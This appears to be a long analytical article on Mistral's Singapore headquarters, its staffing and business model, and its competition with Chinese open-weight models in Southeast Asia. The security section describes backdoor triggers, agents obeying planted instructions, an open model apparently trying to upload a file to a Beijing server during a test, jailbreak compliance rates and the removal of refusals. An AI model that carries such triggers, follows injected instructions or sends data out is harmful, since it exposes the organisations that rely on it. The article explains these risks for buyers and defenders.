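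ST Engineering's agreement concerns AGIL Trust, its system for detecting deepfakes and misinformation in several kinds of media. Frontier Enterprise reports that Mistral will add fact-checking agents, giving public security agencies "two-layer validation".

The companies have not explained in detail how the two layers work, but each can catch deceptions that the other would miss. Suppose somebody posts a video of a flooded underground station and claims that it shows Singapore this morning. If the video is real but comes from another country, a deepfake detector will find nothing wrong with it. A fact-checking agent could pick out the claim, search for reports of a flood and find the original video. If somebody forges a recording of a minister that contains only true statements, the fact-checking agent would find no false claims, but the detector could identify the forgery.

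A second layer also brings more false alarms, depending on how the software combines the results. As an illustration, take 10,000 posts a day, of which 100 are false. Assume that each layer catches 70% of the false posts and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule | False posts caught | Genuine posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 70 | 495 |
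| Flag a post if either layer objects | 91 | 965 |
| Flag a post only if both object | 49 | 25 |

The third rule would leave officers only 74 posts to check, but it would miss the flood video every time because the layers detect different things. To catch such posts, an agency has to accept more false alarms or rank the flagged posts by how much harm they could do. The agent also needs to be able to answer "unknown", because there may be no reliable reports to check against in the first minutes of a real emergency.

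### Reconciling the staffing figures

Mistral's staffing figures refer to different places and dates, and some are targets:

| Date | Place | Staff | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Singapore | About 40 | Actual |
| End of 2026 | Singapore | 100 | Target set by May |
| 20 November 2026 | Asia-Pacific | Just under 100 | Implied by the growth plan |
| 2027 | Asia-Pacific | 200, mostly in Singapore | Target |

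Ang writes that Mistral's regional headcount will double to 200, while Eastmoney's *Mistral计划在新加坡开设区域中心 将亚太地区员工人数增加一倍* (2026) reports that it will more than double. So in November, with six weeks of the year left, Mistral had slightly fewer than 100 people across the region and had not yet reached its target of 100 in Singapore alone.

Mistral plans to have 200 staff in total, according to Young's article, although the headline refers to filling 200 roles. Mistral needs a little over 100 more people, plus replacements for anyone who leaves. "By 2027" presumably means during that year, because otherwise Mistral would have to double its staff in six weeks. If it has until December 2027, it needs about eight net hires a month. It added fewer than 10 a month in Singapore between May and November, so the target looks achievable at close to the recent pace.

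Soon told Young that about 70% of the Singapore office is for forward deployment, and told Ang that engineers and scientists in such roles make up over 70% of the team. If the share stays at 70% when the office reaches 200 staff, about 140 will be technical staff who work with customers. The other 60 or so would include sales, operations and administration.

The 70% includes both engineers and scientists, so it is hard to judge how much research the "extended Science Hub" will do. Soon told Ang that Mistral wants a "deep scientific core" in Singapore and that almost all recent hires were in science and engineering. But a scientist there could be adapting models for customers rather than designing the next base model.

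Mistral wants to split its hiring evenly between local and international staff. With a little over 100 people to hire, it needs to find about 50 in Singapore and persuade about 50 others to move there. Soon said the company will recruit from leading universities and that it accepts that workers in Singapore cannot fill every role.

### How many projects 140 people can run

As an illustration rather than a forecast, Mistral could run 28 projects at once with 140 technical staff in teams of five. In practice it would run fewer, because people take leave, attend training, help with sales and wait for their next project. Consultancies call the share of working time spent on customers' projects "utilisation". Mistral lists it among the measures to track in its advertisement for an operations manager, along with the time needed to staff a project.

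Assume that utilisation is 75% and each project takes six months:

| | Everyone always on a project | 75% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| People on projects | 140 | 105 |
| Projects at once | 28 | 21 |
| Projects a year | 56 | 42 |
| Revenue needed per project | €3.6 million | €4.8 million |

The last row is based on Mistral's revenue target for 2026, which works out at €1 million for each of the 1,000 employees the company had in May, according to figures in VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI*. To match that, 200 people in Asia-Pacific would have to bring in €200 million a year.

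If each person costs €200,000 a year in pay and overheads, a team of five costs €500,000 for six months. Even if Mistral charged double that for their labour, it would earn only €1 million of the €4.8 million. The rest would have to come from licences, subscriptions and computing. Reaching the total gets easier with time, because customers from earlier projects may keep paying after the engineers have moved on.

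Larger projects use up staff much faster. Phoenix had eight Mistral employees among its core contributors. If every project needed eight people for a year, the same 105 people could complete only 13 a year. Mistral also plans a joint centre with RE:AI and, according to Pipeline, has agreed to contribute resources, where applicable, to projects at a centre that Singtel's infrastructure business has with Nvidia.

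The operations manager's tasks include developing offers with a fixed price or a price that depends on results, which adds risk for Mistral. Customers like these offers because they know what they will pay or what they will get. But if Mistral charged a fixed €1 million and the team took nine months instead of six, its cost would rise from €500,000 to €750,000 and its margin would fall from 50% to 25%. Connecting old databases tends to overrun because engineers often find out how bad the data is only after they start.

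### Why it may win customers, and why it may scale badly

Mistral Large 3 is free to download, but the download doesn't include someone to connect it to a ministry's records. Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, told Ang that a working system needs a model, the technology around it and forward-deployed engineers, and that Chinese suppliers usually lack at least one of these.

The best evidence for this approach is that customers have come back. DSO started a second project, and HTX signed a contract, then a memorandum, then a master agreement. But both have large technical teams and unusually strong reasons to want their own models. A hospital or a shipping company may be satisfied with an ordinary chatbot subscription.

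The main objection to placing engineers with customers is that each new project needs more staff. Mistral can serve more requests by adding GPUs, but in the example above it can't start a 29th project without a 29th team. The approach also conflicts somewhat with the promise of sovereignty. A customer needs fewer of Mistral's engineers after a good handover, but a bad one leaves it dependent on a few people whom another company could hire away.

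Mistral's main answer is to reuse what it builds. On its services page, the company promises to standardise what works, and the operations manager is supposed to turn successful projects into repeatable methods. If ten Singapore agencies use the same database, a connector built for the first project would save a lot of work on the other nine. It would save much less in Indonesia or Japan, where the databases, languages and procurement rules differ.

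If a partner such as NCS did the integration and Mistral supplied only two people per project, 105 people could support 52 projects at once instead of 21. But Mistral would give up part of the fee, and NCS would have the closer relationship with the customer and could recommend another company's model next time.

Forward deployment therefore suits a few dozen large customers better than the region's many smaller companies. A few dozen customers may be enough for Mistral's 2027 plans, provided they also buy its software and computing.

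### Competition for the same people

Singapore offered Mistral experienced manufacturing engineers and existing government customers. The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong* (2026) notes that Singapore is also open to suppliers from both the US and China, while some leading American AI tools are unavailable in Hong Kong.

The same advantages attract Mistral's competitors. More than 40 AI companies opened or announced a Singapore office in 2026, according to Bloomberg data in that article. They include Anthropic, the data company Databricks and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. Almost half are American, and most of those chose Singapore for their first office in Asia. The count also includes Mistral, which has had an office there since January 2025, so not all of them are new to the city.

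OpenAI is probably the most direct competitor for forward-deployed engineers. It is recruiting for similar work (*AI Deployment Engineer, Startups*) and for more senior staff who look after a set of customers (*Applied AI Architect*). Young's newspaper has reported that OpenAI was in talks to lease about 100,000 square feet of offices in Singapore. At 100 to 150 square feet per person, that would hold 670 to 1,000 people, several times Mistral's planned staff for the whole region.

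Scientists can also choose other AI labs in Singapore. Google DeepMind announced a research lab there in November 2025, after more than doubling its Asia-Pacific team in a year. In *We’re expanding our presence in Singapore to advance AI*, its chief operating officer, Ibrahim (2025), gave the country's openness to global talent as one reason for the expansion. Nvidia is setting up a lab for embodied AI and efficient computing, with manufacturing as a main application, so it will want many of the same robotics specialists as Mistral.

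Local companies are hiring too. NCS plans to triple its embedded engineers to more than 300, which means hiring about 200, roughly twice as many people as Mistral plans to add across Asia-Pacific. As Mistral's partner, NCS could ease its shortage of engineers, but it could also worsen the shortage by competing for the same people. Temus, a Singapore technology services company, plans to hire another 50 AI professionals with government support.

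Mistral can offer engineers a chance to train models for customers and sometimes see their work used in national security. It may struggle to match the pay at much richer American companies. Soon's plan to recruit from universities would help because graduates cost less, but they would need experienced colleagues to lead their projects.

### What the government offers

Singapore is trying to attract AI companies with methods it developed for banks, chip makers and biotechnology companies. Officials build relationships with the largest AI companies overseas, and the government assigns staff to guide newcomers, The Business Times reports. Officials used the Formula One race in Singapore in October 2026 to court a group of AI founders with dinners and discussion panels, and several left with plans for a new office.

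Mistral's new headquarters looks a lot like what one government programme is trying to attract. EDB describes a strategy to persuade mid-sized technology companies to put both their regional base and an international research hub in Singapore. Digital Industry Singapore, a joint office of three government agencies, leads the programme. However, it is for companies with about $200 million in annual revenue, and Mistral is aiming for several times that.

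The government also provides places to test products. *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026), a release from IMDA, the agency that promotes and regulates digital technology, describes a robot test site in the Punggol Digital District. An exemption from the usual transport rules will let several companies run delivery, cleaning and security robots in public areas. The site would be useful for measuring how well Robostral Navigate handles crowds, but Mistral is not among the eight companies IMDA names.

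OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to strengthening Singapore's AI industry as part of an agreement with the digital ministry, according to the same release.

No public grant, tax break or other incentive for Mistral has been disclosed, though one may exist, since governments often negotiate such terms privately. The known support came through contracts and joint projects with the defence ministry and HTX.

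## Competition with Chinese open-weight models in Southeast Asia

Mistral's main argument against American suppliers is that customers should hold their own copy of the model. This argument does not work against Chinese suppliers, because Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (which makes GLM) also let people download their models' weights. Many organisations in Singapore already use these models. To win those customers, Mistral has to offer a better model, a lower price or more help, or earn more trust.

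### Chinese models already in use

The government's own research programme is the most prominent user. SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages In One Network, is a family of models from AI Singapore. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, describes it as one of two national language models in a S$70 million programme. According to Computer Weekly, earlier versions were meant to make Southeast Asian data more than a minor part of the training of American models.

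In November 2025, AI Singapore released a version of its SEA-LION model trained from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Version 4.5 followed in May 2026. According to its download page, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the team started from a newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and trained it by distillation from another Qwen model with 397 billion.

Ang reports that OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks, runs more than 30 internal tools on open models, including DeepSeek. Donald MacDonald, who heads the bank's data office, told CFOtech Asia that running one contact-centre tool in the public cloud would have cost $3 million in fees, and that the bank has 30 such uses. OCBC runs the models on its own GPUs instead. MacDonald also thinks open models catch up with new commercial ones within two or three months and are good enough for the bank.

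OCBC used to run a Mistral model. An undated article in The Edge Singapore describes the bank's data scientists working almost exclusively with open models such as Meta's Llama 3.2 and Mistral's Mixtral, an early mixture-of-experts model. The bank had built a test environment for new models, which MacDonald said were appearing every week. A bank that works this way can adopt a Mistral model without paying Mistral, and can replace it just as easily.

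The IT services company NCS sees the same demand among its clients. Its chief AI officer, Edward Chen, says in Computer Weekly's *NCS* (2026) that the best open-weight models come from China and that adoption among clients is very good. He adds that even government customers are increasingly open to running downloaded models on their own infrastructure. NCS uses Qwen in its own products, including its assistant, NCS GPT. Chen gave no figures, and NCS earns money from installing such models. However, it also installs American models and has no obvious reason to favour Chinese ones.

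The evidence from other countries in the region is thinner. Ang writes that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across Southeast Asia, but both of her examples are from Singapore. A downloaded model does not send usage data to its developer, so nobody can count how many companies in Jakarta or Hanoi run Qwen. SEA-LION may also be spreading Alibaba's technology in these countries. Version 4.5 is a modified Qwen model that AI Singapore tuned for Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and anyone can use it commercially.

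### Why AI Singapore used Qwen

AI Singapore does not explain its choice of Qwen on the model's page, but three advantages are fairly clear. The first is language. Qwen3-32B covers 119 languages and dialects, and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, according to TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025). A base model that already knows some Thai and Burmese needs less extra training than one that knows mostly English.

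Alibaba also provided technical support, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the tests. Alibaba says the model was trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. That is a tenth of the text used in Phoenix's continued pretraining, but Phoenix's training also had to cover Singapore's laws, and Phoenix has almost four times as many parameters.

Small size was probably the other advantage. According to Alibaba Cloud, the November 2025 model also came in compressed versions that store each parameter in 8 or 4 bits. At 4 bits, 32 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, which a well-equipped desktop computer can hold. Small businesses and charities in the region are much more likely to have such a computer than a server with many of Nvidia's best chips.

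At launch, AI Singapore's model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore ran the evaluation itself, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports that SEA-LION has versions built on four open foundation models, including Llama, Google's Gemma and Qwen. The switch was therefore less final than TechNode's headline suggests. SEA-LION's developers can reuse the regional datasets and tests with each new base model, so they could also try a Mistral model if one seemed better.

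### Mistral Large 4 against the leading Chinese models

Mistral's strongest model, Mistral Large 4, which the company nicknamed "Le Chonk", is much larger than any model AI Singapore uses. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) puts it at about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. The router picks 4 of 128 experts each time, and one more expert always runs. The model accepts text and images and can process a million tokens at once.

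Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. The table compares the main models on this index and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer:

| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Weights |
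|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 | 67% | Open since November 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 | 31% | Open |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 | 40% | Open |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 26 | 41% | Open, with a limit on hosting |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Released after the October results | 48.5% | Closed |

Mistral's index score comes from version 5.0.1, a minor update of the version 5 that Artificial Analysis used for the other models. The Terminal-Bench scores also come from more than one set of tests, and Alibaba itself published Qwen4-Max's score. But these differences are unlikely to explain Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead of 20 points on the index or 26 on Terminal-Bench. It is clearly the strongest open-weight model in the table.

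The best closed model in October, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on the index. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, scored 36, more than any model whose weights were then available. A customer that insists on holding the weights therefore gives up some quality, and gives up more if it also rules out Chinese models.

An earlier test had similar results. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the October preview of Large 4 scored 38 on the previous version of the index, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the same version later that month. Large 4 ranked as the best model from outside the United States and China, but there are few models in that group.

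### The coding claim

Ang reports that Large 4 beats DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index. Mistral, however, gives Large 4 a score of 48% and calls it "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3, although Large 4 uses 47% fewer tokens per task on average. Customers pay for every token, and an agent that uses fewer tokens usually finishes sooner.

When Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 were reasonable models to compare it with, since Artificial Analysis had ranked them joint first among open-weight models two days earlier. Mistral also used the older Kimi K3, because Moonshot had launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service but had not yet published the weights. A week later, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the new model was available to download. By the time Mistral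 opened its headquarters on 20 November, its comparison no longer included the best open model.

Mistral also says that Large 4 leads on FrontierCode 2.0, in which a model changes real open-source software and graders decide whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. It reports 19.7% for Large 4 and 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a difference of about half a task on a test of 132. When Artificial Analysis ran the same test with its own software, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%. Scores can vary with the software that connects the model to the task, the model version and the amount of reasoning allowed, so Mistral's lead is very weak evidence that Large 4 is better.

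Human preferences are stronger evidence in Mistral's favor. In Surge AI's blind comparisons, graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's and Kimi K3's 64% of the time each, and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 56% of the time. They preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's 78% of the time. Mistral chose the competing models and did not include Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Large 4 scored 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well a model finds, reproduces and repairs software flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 56%. These scores appear in a chart in Mistral's announcement and contradict the claim in its summary that Large 4 leads open models in defensive security too. An agency buying a model for cybersecurity should include both Chinese models in its own tests.

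### Regional languages

None of these rankings measures how well a model writes Thai or Malay, which may matter more to a customer in the region than how well it codes. Mistral says that Large 4 is fluent in more than 160 languages, compared with the 119 listed for Qwen3, but these counts do not measure how good a model is in each language. Phoenix scores slightly higher than Qwen 3.5 at reading Malay and Tamil, but HTX and Mistral had trained it further on regional text, so its scores are weak evidence of how well Large 4 handles those languages.

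SEA-HELM would be a better way to compare them. AI Singapore runs each test eight times, with prompts in the local language, and averages the results. The tests cover translation, summaries, conversation and cultural knowledge. One requires a model to follow precise instructions, such as starting its answer with a certain word. A model fails if it follows the instructions but answers in the wrong language, as models trained mostly on English are prone to do.

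A ministry could add its own documents to these tests and run them on Large 4 and a current Qwen model. The smaller model might well score higher in some languages, especially after AI Singapore's extra training.

### What the models cost

Suppose a bank uses a hosted model to summarise 10,000 customer calls a day. Each transcript is 4,000 tokens long and each summary 500. Over 30 days, the bank sends 1.2 billion tokens and receives 150 million. Its bill is:

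cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. Moonshot charges $2 and $10, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and Alibaba charges $1.50 and $4.50 for Qwen4-Max, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). For Z.ai, the example uses GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists it at $1.40 and $4.40.

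| Model | Input | Output | Total for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | $840 | $315 | $1,155 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1,680 | $660 | $2,340 |
| Qwen4-Max | $1,800 | $675 | $2,475 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2,400 | $1,500 | $3,900 |

Mistral is by far the cheapest of the four, despite the reputation of Chinese models for low prices. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs more than three times as much but is also a much better model. The comparison leaves out smaller models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which may well undercut Mistral and would probably be good enough for summarising calls.

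The amount a model writes can matter as much as its price, because vendors usually charge for the reasoning it writes before its answer. If Large 4 produced 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each summary, the bank's bill would rise by $1,260 to $2,415, more than double and about as much as it would pay for Qwen4-Max without reasoning. Mistral lets customers choose from three levels of reasoning, and a bank would want the lowest for a job like this.

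At Mistral's prices, OCBC's estimated $3 million would buy about 780 million of the summaries in the example. The bank must have expected much higher prices, or a tool that sends far more text to the model with each call. Prices this low weaken the financial case for running a model on one's own GPUs, although the bank also wants to keep its data on its own premises.

### What customers need to run the models themselves

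For customers who run a model on their own machines, the number of parameters matters more than the list price. Large 4 needs about 1,050 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Six Nvidia B200 chips could hold it but would have only about 30 gigabytes left for users' conversations, so a customer would probably use eight. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and would fit on five.

Alibaba's smaller models need far less memory and computation than Large 4. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes a model for local use whose weights Alibaba released in early December. The name means it has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. At one byte each, the parameters take up 35 gigabytes, a thirtieth of the memory Large 4 needs, and the model does about a sixteenth of the arithmetic per token.

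SEA-LION 4.5 also runs on a single chip. In AI Singapore's test on an Nvidia H100, it used 51 gibibytes of memory and ran at 49 tokens a second for one user. A million-token conversation would take much more memory, but few customers will need one often.

Mistral may find its small models easier to sell in the region than Large 4, because few companies there can justify using eight of Nvidia's most expensive chips to run one model. Governments can, but they will want evidence that the larger model does their work better.

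Large 4's licence also limits how companies can use it. Maier notes that a company needs a separate agreement with Mistral to offer the model to others as a service. A bank can still use it internally for free. SEA-LION's MIT licence has no such restriction, so any cloud provider in the region can sell access to it. Mistral's restriction protects its own cloud business but may also slow the spread of its model.

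### Whether Chinese suppliers offer only a model

Mistral's revenue chief, Janiewicz, says Chinese suppliers usually lack deployment technology, workflow software or engineers. Each part of this claim is worth checking separately.

The basic deployment software is free. AI Singapore's page for SEA-LION gives short commands for running the model with vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that serve language models to many users. A competent engineer could have it working within a day. Large organisations also need access controls, monitoring and backup machines, which take much longer to set up, but they do not have to buy these from the company that trained the model.

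For workflows, Alibaba offers two applications, QwenWork for office tasks and Qoder for programmers. It has also launched Wukong, a platform that builds AI agents into a company's processes, according to Computer Weekly. Alibaba sells access to its models through its cloud business. Mistral would have to show that its own software is better.

Alibaba has also provided expert help in Singapore. It gave AI Singapore technical support of the kind that Mistral sells, although neither Alibaba nor AI Singapore has published how many Alibaba engineers took part or for how long. In July 2026, Alibaba Cloud and NCS announced a partnership to supply AI to organisations across the region. Janiewicz's claim is therefore wrong about Alibaba, at least in Singapore, but it may be right about Moonshot and Z.ai, whose customers there would probably have to rely on somebody else for installation and support.

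Customers who want help installing a Chinese open-weight model can easily find it from companies other than the model's developer. NCS has 15,000 staff across Asia-Pacific, 75 times as many as Mistral plans to have there, though most of them do other work. Its Sunshine.AI software lets customers build and supervise AI agents in their own environments, using whichever model they choose. Singtel, NCS's parent company, already uses part of it. A hospital could have NCS install Alibaba's Qwen and connect it to patient records without any engineers from Alibaba.

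This is awkward for Mistral because NCS is also its partner. In July, engineers from Mistral, OpenAI, Alibaba and Moonshot appeared on the same conference programme. NCS's chief executive, Sam Liew, said customers come to him because he is not locked into a single product.

Mistral's advantage is narrower than Janiewicz suggests. An integrator that downloads Qwen gets no help comparable to the training data and scientists' time that Mistral gave HTX. This help may matter more than 20 points on an index to an organisation that wants to train a model in depth, but it hardly matters to one that wants a good chatbot by the end of the quarter.

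### Which security risks remain when the weights run offline

A model's nationality matters most when its developer runs it. A customer that sends documents to a server in China has to consider what Chinese law allows the authorities there to demand. Running the model on its own machines removes that risk but leaves others:

| Risk | Developer's servers | Customer's machines, online | Customer's machines, air-gapped |
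|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can read the data | Yes | Only if the system sends it out | No |
| The developer can cut off access | Yes | No | No |
| The model gives politically slanted answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model obeys instructions planted by an attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it cannot send data out |
| The model contains a hidden trigger | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The same table applies to French and American models, although the likely slant and the government with power over the developer would be different.

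The second column needs care when a model works as an agent. Weights alone cannot send data, but an agent can if its operator gives it internet access. Stan reports that in October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere found Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next trying to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere competes with Alibaba for business customers. The incident does not show that anyone intended the upload, since a model could learn the address of a Chinese storage service from code in its training data and reproduce it. A bank's file would be exposed either way, so the bank should let agents contact only approved addresses, whatever model it uses.

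Political slant is harder to block because it is in the weights. Chinese rules require public AI services to respect the government's positions, and developers train their models accordingly. A Philippine agency would not want a model that repeats Beijing's claims in the South China Sea, which the Philippines disputes. A bank that uses a model to summarise calls about lost cards would rarely notice the slant. Further training can change some slanted answers, but engineers have to look for them first. The SEA-HELM tests that AI Singapore lists cover toxicity and cultural knowledge but not political bias.

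A hidden trigger would be even harder to find. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, and then write insecure code or leave out important facts. Nobody can rule this out by inspecting the model's billions of parameters, and ordinary tests will miss the trigger unless they happen to include the phrase. An air-gapped network prevents the model from sending secrets out, but the model could still give a planner bad advice. A defence ministry therefore has good reason to prefer a supplier whose training it can observe, as DSO and HTX could when they worked with Mistral. A ministry that only downloads Large 4 doesn't get that protection.

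### What tests of Chinese models have found

The best-known official evaluation comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which tested several DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents using that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those using American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American ones.

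These are serious weaknesses, and running the weights offline would not remove them. But the American government was comparing a Chinese competitor with American companies, and DeepSeek has since replaced the models tested. The results also do not describe every Chinese developer, so a buyer learns more from testing a particular model than from knowing which country it comes from. When Mistral measured how often models refuse malicious requests about hacking, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 51%, GLM-5.3 87% and Kimi K3 94%, compared with almost 97% for Mistral's own Large 4.

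Alibaba has begun to respond to such concerns. Stan reports that Alibaba removed data from Qwen4-Max's training that would make a model better at attacking computers, but kept data on finding and fixing flaws. It also added training to make the model less likely to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. However, Qwen4-Max is closed, so customers cannot run a model with these improvements on their own machines unless Alibaba also applies them to its open models.

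Safeguards are also easier to remove from open models than from hosted ones. Maier points out that anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, and this applies to Mistral as much as to its rivals. AI Singapore warns that it has not aligned SEA-LION 4.5 for safety or tested its resistance to hostile prompts, and leaves both tasks to the organisation that uses it. A company that chooses SEA-LION because the government supports it could easily overlook that warning.

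### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. In this kind of distillation, a company sends many questions to a rival's hosted model and trains its own model on the answers.

Training a model on another model's answers costs little compared with other ways of improving it. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, which implies a price of $20 per million output tokens for Opus. Ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each would therefore cost $200,000. Anthropic has spent far more to build the model, which is why it and OpenAI restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing products.

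Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, and both Phoenix and SEA-LION depend on it. But the licence of Phoenix's teacher, Mistral Large 3, allows this use, while the American companies' terms forbid it for competitors.

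Sources also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three spoke anonymously, and outsiders have little evidence for judging their claims because none of the companies publishes its full training data.

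A bank in Singapore that has already downloaded DeepSeek will not lose the model because of this dispute. But Washington could later restrict the accused companies, and a bank with American business might then decide that using their models was not worth the legal trouble. New Chinese models might also improve more slowly if American developers managed to stop the practice. Mistral stands to gain in both cases, and it can tell cautious customers that it trained Large 4 from scratch in Europe.

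### Why governments may want both

A government that chooses only Chinese models depends on Chinese companies continuing to give them away. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships, and released the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B less than three weeks later. Alibaba may increasingly give away small models and charge for its best one. Customers can keep using the older weights, but would fall behind. Mistral could make the same choice, and has already tightened some of its licences.

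Choosing only Mistral also has drawbacks. The buyer gives up the strongest open model and has less bargaining power if its staff know only one supplier's technology.

Singapore has avoided both problems by using several suppliers, which also helps it avoid taking sides as a small country that trades with both China and the West. Indonesia or Vietnam could do something similar at lower cost by focusing on good test questions and training data in their own languages, which they could reuse with any supplier's model.

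This probably means that many governments will give Mistral some of their work, but very few will give it all. Its best prospects are agencies that cannot accept a Chinese model for secret work and are willing to pay for help in training their own models. Banks like OCBC will be much harder to win as paying customers because they already have the engineers and GPUs to run whichever free model is best at the time.
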